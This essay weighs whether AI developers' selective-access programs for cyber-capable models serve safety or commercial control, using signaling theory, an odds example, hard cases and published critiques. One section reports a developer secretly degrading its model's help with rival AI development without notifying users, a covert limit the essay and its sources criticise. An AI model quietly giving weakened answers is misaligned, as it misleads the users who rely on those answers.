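Decision-makers with no product to protect can also be secretive. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership in the government's "trusted partner" program as among the most sought-after in corporate America, even though people outside the administration were confused about it. Officials may have political reasons for keeping quiet.

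Haste can explain vague criteria better at the start of a program than later on. Anthropic published its list of evidence for Red Team Access within two months of creating the tier, as one might expect from a developer that launched first and wrote the details afterward. OpenAI's four factors for Daybreak are vague, and they had the same wording in late November as in June. By late November the company had been running a cyber program for nine months, so haste is a weaker explanation.

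Clear rules can serve a self-interested developer very well, so the reasoning also rests on a doubtful assumption that such a developer would avoid them. A developer that wanted to favor its biggest customers could run a public, stable and consistently applied program that requires an audit only they can afford.

The record is also more mixed than the reasoning suggests. Both companies gave weeks of notice before tightening their login rules, but much less when they changed who may join. Neither publishes approval rates, so hardly anyone outside the companies knows whether they treat applicants evenly, though the missing figures are not evidence of favoritism.

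A program can serve safety and control at once, which is why Axios called selective access the "best of both worlds" for Anthropic and OpenAI. A rule that keeps an exploit tool from a thief may also keep it from a start-up with a rival product. Because both motives can favor the same decision, the useful evidence about which is stronger comes from decisions where safety and self-interest conflict.

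### Costly signals

Economists have studied a similar problem in hiring. An employer cannot see how productive applicants are, and all of them will say they are productive. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) showed that a signal such as education can separate more productive applicants from less productive ones only if it is easier for the more productive ones to get.

In Spence's example, less productive workers are worth 1 to the employer and more productive workers are worth 2. Education costs the less productive workers twice as much because they find it harder. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Reaching that threshold would cost a less productive worker 1.5 and leave 0.5, so it is better to skip it and earn 1. It would cost a more productive worker 0.75 and leave 1.25, so the education is worth getting. Any threshold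 between 1 and 2 units separates the groups in this way. If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice, and the employer could not use a diploma to tell them apart.

Publishing eligibility criteria doesn't show whether a developer cares about safety or control, because it takes a few days of staff time either way. Admitting a direct competitor is stronger evidence that a developer cares about safety. Either kind of developer may lose some sales by doing so, but one that wants control also gives up the exclusion that made the program worthwhile to it.

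How much a developer wants to admit two other kinds of applicant also depends on its goals. A researcher who has embarrassed the developer by breaking its safeguards is useful if it wants to find weaknesses but a nuisance if it wants to look good. A two-person firm takes as long to review as a large customer and brings in far less money, so a developer seeking revenue has less reason to admit it. In all these cases, the applicant has to be admitted on the same evidence as everyone else, because admitting a competitor only after it signs a large contract shows that the developer wants the revenue.

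Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has applied the idea of costly signals to AI policy, where a company's incentives may differ from its home government's. Applying the idea to trusted access requires some care, for two reasons that Spence gives.

Spence's model leaves out reputation because it covers people who enter a market too rarely to invest in being known as honest. But AI developers deal with the same customers and regulators for years. A developer that wants control could admit a few competitors early to win trust, then tighten the rules once customers depend on its models. Admitting competitors is therefore better evidence of a safety motive if the developer keeps doing it after customers have become dependent.

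A signal that is informative about one kind of job can be useless for another. For example, helping a competitor fix its own code is weaker evidence of how Anthropic treats rivals than approving a product that competes with Claude Security would be.

A developer's failure to send the costly signal of admitting competitors is harder to interpret. The developer may have refused a competitor because the competitor's security was poor. Admitting rivals also loses a developer money, which some companies won't accept even if they sincerely care about safety.

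### A hypothetical in odds

Some invented numbers show how differently the two kinds of evidence should count. Suppose every developer is either mainly safety-minded or mainly control-minded, and an observer starts out thinking the two equally likely, which means odds of 1 to 1. The observer also has these beliefs about how each type behaves:

| What the developer does | Safety-minded developers | Control-minded developers | Multiply the odds of safety by |
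|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes its criteria | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Does not publish them | 40% | 60% | 0.67 |
| Admits direct competitors | 70% | 10% | 7 |
| Refuses direct competitors | 30% | 90% | 0.33 |

The multiplier is the first percentage divided by the second. If the developer publishes its criteria and admits competitors, the odds become 1 × 1.5 × 7, or 10.5 to 1 in favor of safety, which is a probability of about 91%.

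Most of the change in probability comes from whether the developer admits competitors. Published criteria alone would raise the probability that a program is about safety from 50% to 60%, and unpublished criteria alone would lower it to 40%. On these numbers, secrecy alone is far too weak to show that a program is about control. The odds of safety would be about 4.7 to 1, or 82%, for a developer that admits competitors but doesn't publish its criteria, and 1 to 2, or 33%, for one that publishes its criteria but refuses competitors.

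Multiplying the numbers is correct only if the two signs are independent among developers of the same type, so that those that publish their criteria are just as likely to admit competitors as those that don't. That may well be false, because a control-minded company worried about an antitrust case might do both on its lawyers' advice. Suppose every control-minded developer that admits competitors also publishes its criteria. The 10% that admit competitors are then all among the 40% that publish, so a quarter of those that publish also admit competitors. Once the observer has counted publication, admitting competitors multiplies the odds by only 70/25, or 2.8, which makes the final odds 4.2 to 1, a probability of about 81%.

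The result also depends on the starting odds. An observer who starts at 1 to 4 because the developer sells a competing product would reach about 2.6 to 1 with independent signs, and almost exactly even odds with the dependent ones.

Nobody has measured these percentages for real developers, and a developer with mixed motives doesn't fit either column. The example is mainly useful for ranking the evidence.

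### Limits on helping rival AI developers

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it also restricted the model's help with frontier AI development, which bears directly on how it treats rivals. Anthropic deliberately weakened Fable's answers to these requests without showing users a notice, although it did show one for the cyber and biology safeguards.

According to Goldman's (2026) *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic disclosed the limits in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, a safety document. The limits covered work such as designing AI chips and building the systems that train large models. Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

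Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* reproduces the paragraph in which Anthropic gives a safety reason alongside a commercial rule. Anthropic wrote that recent models can speed up their own development, and that using Claude to develop competing models already violated its terms of service.

After an outcry, Anthropic apologized and made the limits visible. It explained that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because users can probe it, while a hidden one can be narrower and ready sooner (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*). Anthropic then revised the system card to say that flagged requests would go to an Opus model. It kept the restriction itself, which Willison would have preferred it to drop.

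Commentators disagreed about what this showed. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the hidden limits strengthened the argument that labs use safety to justify monopolistic behavior. *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 curbs target China* (The Next Web, 2026) described the restrictions as a way to keep Chinese labs away from the model. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi thought Anthropic had legitimate reasons, even if some were competitive, not to help anyone else build frontier models, and that the serious mistake was hiding the limits.

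Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, made the objection that best separates safety from control. He argued that if fast AI progress is the danger, Anthropic adds to it whenever its own researchers use the model, which they could still do. Anthropic could reply that it is more careful than its rivals, and that may be true, but most companies would say the same of themselves. The China explanation is plausible for Chinese labs, but it doesn't cover researchers like Nathan Lambert, who works on open models and complained about losing access.

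Anthropic gave up little with the apology and the visible notices, because its rivals still did not get the help. Letting vetted outside researchers use the full model for this work would have been a larger concession. Anthropic's verification programs cover cybersecurity and the life sciences, not AI development. The episode is decent evidence that commercial interests can shape what Anthropic restricts, but weaker evidence about the cyber program, because Anthropic has admitted competitors to it.

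### Four hard cases

Suppose a developer publishes all its criteria, including round-the-clock security staff, a yearly outside audit and $50 million of insurance. Only giant companies can meet them. The first two requirements are clearly linked to risk, because a badly defended account is easier to steal. The insurance pays for damage but does little to prevent it, so it looks more like a way to keep small firms out. The developer's willingness to accept substitutes would help show whether its aim is safety or control. For example, it could let a small firm work in a locked-down environment that the developer runs and monitors, which might be safer than many corporate networks. But building one costs money, so not offering one is only weak evidence that the aim is control.

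The next developer keeps its criteria secret but approves 1,900 of 2,000 applications, or 95%. That is good evidence against a plan to profit by keeping access scarce, but no evidence against a plan to block a few rivals, which secret criteria would make easy to hide. Suppose ten of the applicants sell a product that competes with the developer's, and it refuses eight of them. It has then refused 80% of its competitors and fewer than 5% of everyone else, and its overall approval rate is still 95%.

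In another program, the admission criteria track risk closely, but the developer can remove any member whenever it likes. That developer may be completely fair to applicants and still have great power over members who rely on its model. *AI Neutrality* (2026), a paper on competition among AI companies, compares this power to a kill switch that a dominant provider can use on customers who become competitors. A provider could also slow a customer's service, which is harder to detect. The paper gives the example of Anthropic curtailing its rival xAI's use of Anthropic models through the coding tool Cursor.

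Quick removal serves a safety purpose, but a developer can suspend someone immediately and still allow a review afterward. If it refuses any review, safety becomes a less convincing explanation. A record showing no anticompetitive removals would not rule out harm to competition, because a start-up that fears losing access may quietly drop a competing product before the developer does anything.

Criteria tied to spending or loyalty are the easiest of the four to judge. There is a modest safety argument for considering a customer's payments, since a long billing history is hard to fake and gives the customer something to lose. But a year of small invoices would work about as well as a large contract, so a high minimum spend mostly benefits the developer. OpenAI's oldest biology program has some of this problem because it requires an existing service agreement.

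Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes a requirement that applicants promise to avoid rival models or not to criticize the developer. Such a promise does nothing to prevent misuse, so a developer that required it for entry would be using the program for control, even if its other criteria were sincerely meant for safety.

### The gatekeeper critique

Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (2026) repeats the objection, described earlier, to one company making these decisions alone, and adds that the public had little evidence with which to judge them. For instance, Anthropic had reported that security contractors mostly agreed with the model's severity ratings, but it had not reported how often the model raised false alarms. Anthropic was therefore the main source of evidence that its own restrictions were necessary, which critics can object to without accusing it of bad faith.

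The essay also identifies a risk in choosing only large software companies. Models like Mythos do best on widely used code that resembles their training data, and probably less well on medical devices, factory controls or regional banking software. An attacker who knows those systems could make up for the models' weakness. Fifty well-chosen companies can't supply all the expertise that defenders need. The essay calls for independent audits, mandatory performance figures and funded access for academic and civil-society researchers.

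Singh, writing in the antitrust publication ProMarket, argued that Glasswing might break the US law against agreements that restrain trade. Google could use Mythos to secure its browser but smaller browser makers could not, which would leave them more exposed once similar models became public. Small security firms faced the same disadvantage against CrowdStrike. The partners also shared information and best practices in private, which can reduce competition even if nobody discusses prices.

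Singh noted that OpenAI, Meta and Oracle were missing and that the selection criteria were unclear. Anthropic left more than 40 of the first members unnamed, so it is certain only that these three were not among the launch partners it announced. The legal argument is also incomplete, because nothing public shows that the partners agreed among themselves to keep anyone out, and US law gives a single company more freedom to choose its customers than it gives a group of competitors acting together. Singh's proposed remedy is still sensible. Companies can ask the Justice Department to review a planned collaboration, and officials could check whether partners used the model only to fix flaws. The department expedited reviews of this kind for several medical supply projects during the COVID-19 pandemic.

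R Street Institute's *AI makes the cybersecurity game faster, not new* goes further and opposes tiered access altogether. The free-market think tank argues that attackers can get models that are good enough elsewhere, so restrictions mainly hurt the defenders who are left out. Its best evidence comes from the security start-up Aisle, which gave eight cheap, openly available models the code containing a flaw that Mythos had found in the FreeBSD operating system. All eight detected it, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens (roughly 750,000 words).

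This test is less damaging than it sounds, because Aisle ran the models on the relevant code, and recognizing a flaw there is much easier than finding it in a whole operating system. Schneier on Security also cites research in which models that caught nearly every real bug also reported convincing but false ones in code that was already fixed. R Street itself reports that Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on a test of reproducing known vulnerabilities, compared with 66.6% for a model anyone could use. That gap is meaningful, though perhaps not large enough to justify a long restriction.

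R Street's point about incentives is harder to answer. If access depends on a gatekeeper's approval, companies will hire lawyers and lobbyists with money they could have spent on security, and large companies can afford more of both. Anthropic's published evidence list reduces that advantage.

Restricting access to a model also affects who learns about the flaws it finds. CEPA's *What's the best way to defend against AI hacking* credits Anthropic with restraint but says it is unclear who should decide whom to tell about a flaw, and when, if a private company controls the model that found it. A late disclosure could harm a hospital that never applied for access.

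These concerns are stronger because AI developers increasingly compete with the businesses that buy their models. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers* describes Anthropic's move into markets served by companies such as Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and financial information. According to The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap*, some investors thought the hidden limits in Fable 5 confirmed their fears about relying on a supplier that is also a rival. A security vendor applying for access has the same reason to worry, even if the developer has never treated it unfairly.

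### The case for selective access

Supporters of selective access point out that software flaws take much longer to fix than to find. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) compares restricted release, which gives defenders a head start, to a quarantine. Developers have to test each patch so that it doesn't break anything, and then millions of users have to install it. If everyone gets a powerful bug-finding model on the same day, attackers can use it immediately, while defenders are still testing patches.

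Ee and Kraprayoon acknowledge that restricting access has drawbacks. It delays useful products, makes developers' claims harder to check and divides organizations into those with access and those without. The head start is also short, because openly available models have tended to trail the best ones by about eight months. In that time, hospitals and water utilities need engineers, money and tools that suit their equipment, which access to a powerful model does not provide.

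If a program restricts access to gain time, it should loosen once that time has passed, and outsiders can check whether it does. In June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. If that was right, the case for restricting abilities at that level should start to weaken between December 2026 and June 2027. Restricting newer and stronger models would still make sense. But if Anthropic continued to restrict abilities that anyone could download, it would be hard to believe that safety was the reason.

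The most developed version of the defense predates Glasswing by almost a year. In May 2025, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposed "differential access", or shaping who can use cyber-capable AI so that defenders gain more than attackers. IAPS's *Asymmetry by Design* recommends that developers promote low-risk capabilities as widely as possible, manage access to medium-risk ones by vetting users, and deny high-risk ones by default to all but a few defenders. Which approach applies depends on what the model can do and on each defender's role and maturity (roughly, how well the defender can protect and use the model).

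The proposal is useful evidence because IAPS does not sell AI models. It suggested that developers form small coalitions with organizations central to the software supply chain, such as Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation. All three became Glasswing launch partners. A planner concerned with safety would therefore have produced roughly the same list of famous companies, so their presence on it is poor evidence of control.

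Glasswing followed the proposal less closely in other respects. IAPS gave equal priority to critical organizations with weak security teams, such as many power companies, and said they would need extra help. It ranked independent security researchers next. Anthropic's first group included few organizations of either kind, though it later added more utilities and opened the Cyber Verification Program to individuals. IAPS also suggested that a third party could vet applicants that compete with the developer. Anthropic has not announced a similar arrangement for commercial products. A developer concerned only with safety would have little reason to object to outside vetting, since an independent reviewer could apply the same security standards.

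Other supporters of selective access want the government to have a larger role. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, argue that developers can't see enough of the threats to choose well, because the relevant intelligence is classified. They also point out that Mythos costs about 25 times as much to run as smaller models, so a small utility might be admitted but unable to afford the model. War on the Rocks, a national security publication, published an argument that the administration should decide who gets full-strength cyber tools and that every use should be logged for auditors.

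Moving the decision to the government would remove the developer's conflict of interest but would not make the criteria public. The White House, for example, has not published its own framework. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* calls for public discussion of these questions rather than talks only between technology companies and the executive branch.

The two sides mainly disagree about how far restricted models are ahead of those attackers can already use. If the gap is small, R Street is right that selective access mostly holds back defenders. If it is large, giving defenders a head start could prevent serious attacks. A large gap would justify restricting the model, but it wouldn't show that the developer should choose who gets access. *The dual use gap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests asking who receives the defensive benefits. Local governments and people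 who maintain open-source software on their own could remain exposed even if AI helped defenders more than attackers overall.

### Evidence that would separate the two readings

Either safety or control could plausibly explain most of the patterns in these programs. For each of these patterns, some further fact would make one explanation more likely, but in most cases only the developer knows that fact.

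| Pattern | Safety reading | Control reading | Fact that would separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria are vaguer for higher tiers | Misuse does more harm there, so reviewers need room to judge | The developer can pick favorites where access is worth most | Whether a competitor and a non-competitor with the same evidence get the same answer |
| Changes to who may join come without notice | Staff are struggling to keep up with new models | The developer moves the bar when it suits its business | Dated records of the risk or business event that led to each change |
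| Large companies get access first | Their software protects the most people | They are the most valuable customers | Whether equally important organizations that were not customers got access at the same time |
| The developer's own security product gets the model first | The developer already controls its interface and monitoring | The developer wants a head start | How long approval takes for competing and non-competing products |
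| Refusals come without reasons | Reasons would help fraudsters | Silence hides favoritism | Whether an independent reviewer who sees the full files agrees with the refusals |
| The developer can remove members at its sole discretion | It has to act fast when someone steals an account | Members who depend on the model dare not compete or criticize | A log of removals and their grounds, open to an outside reviewer |
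| The developer limits help with frontier AI development | Faster AI progress is dangerous | The developer wants to protect its lead | Whether it accepts similar limits on its own use of the model |
| Restrictions last for many months | Defenders still need time to fix flaws | Scarce access is more valuable | What an attacker can already do with the best freely available model |
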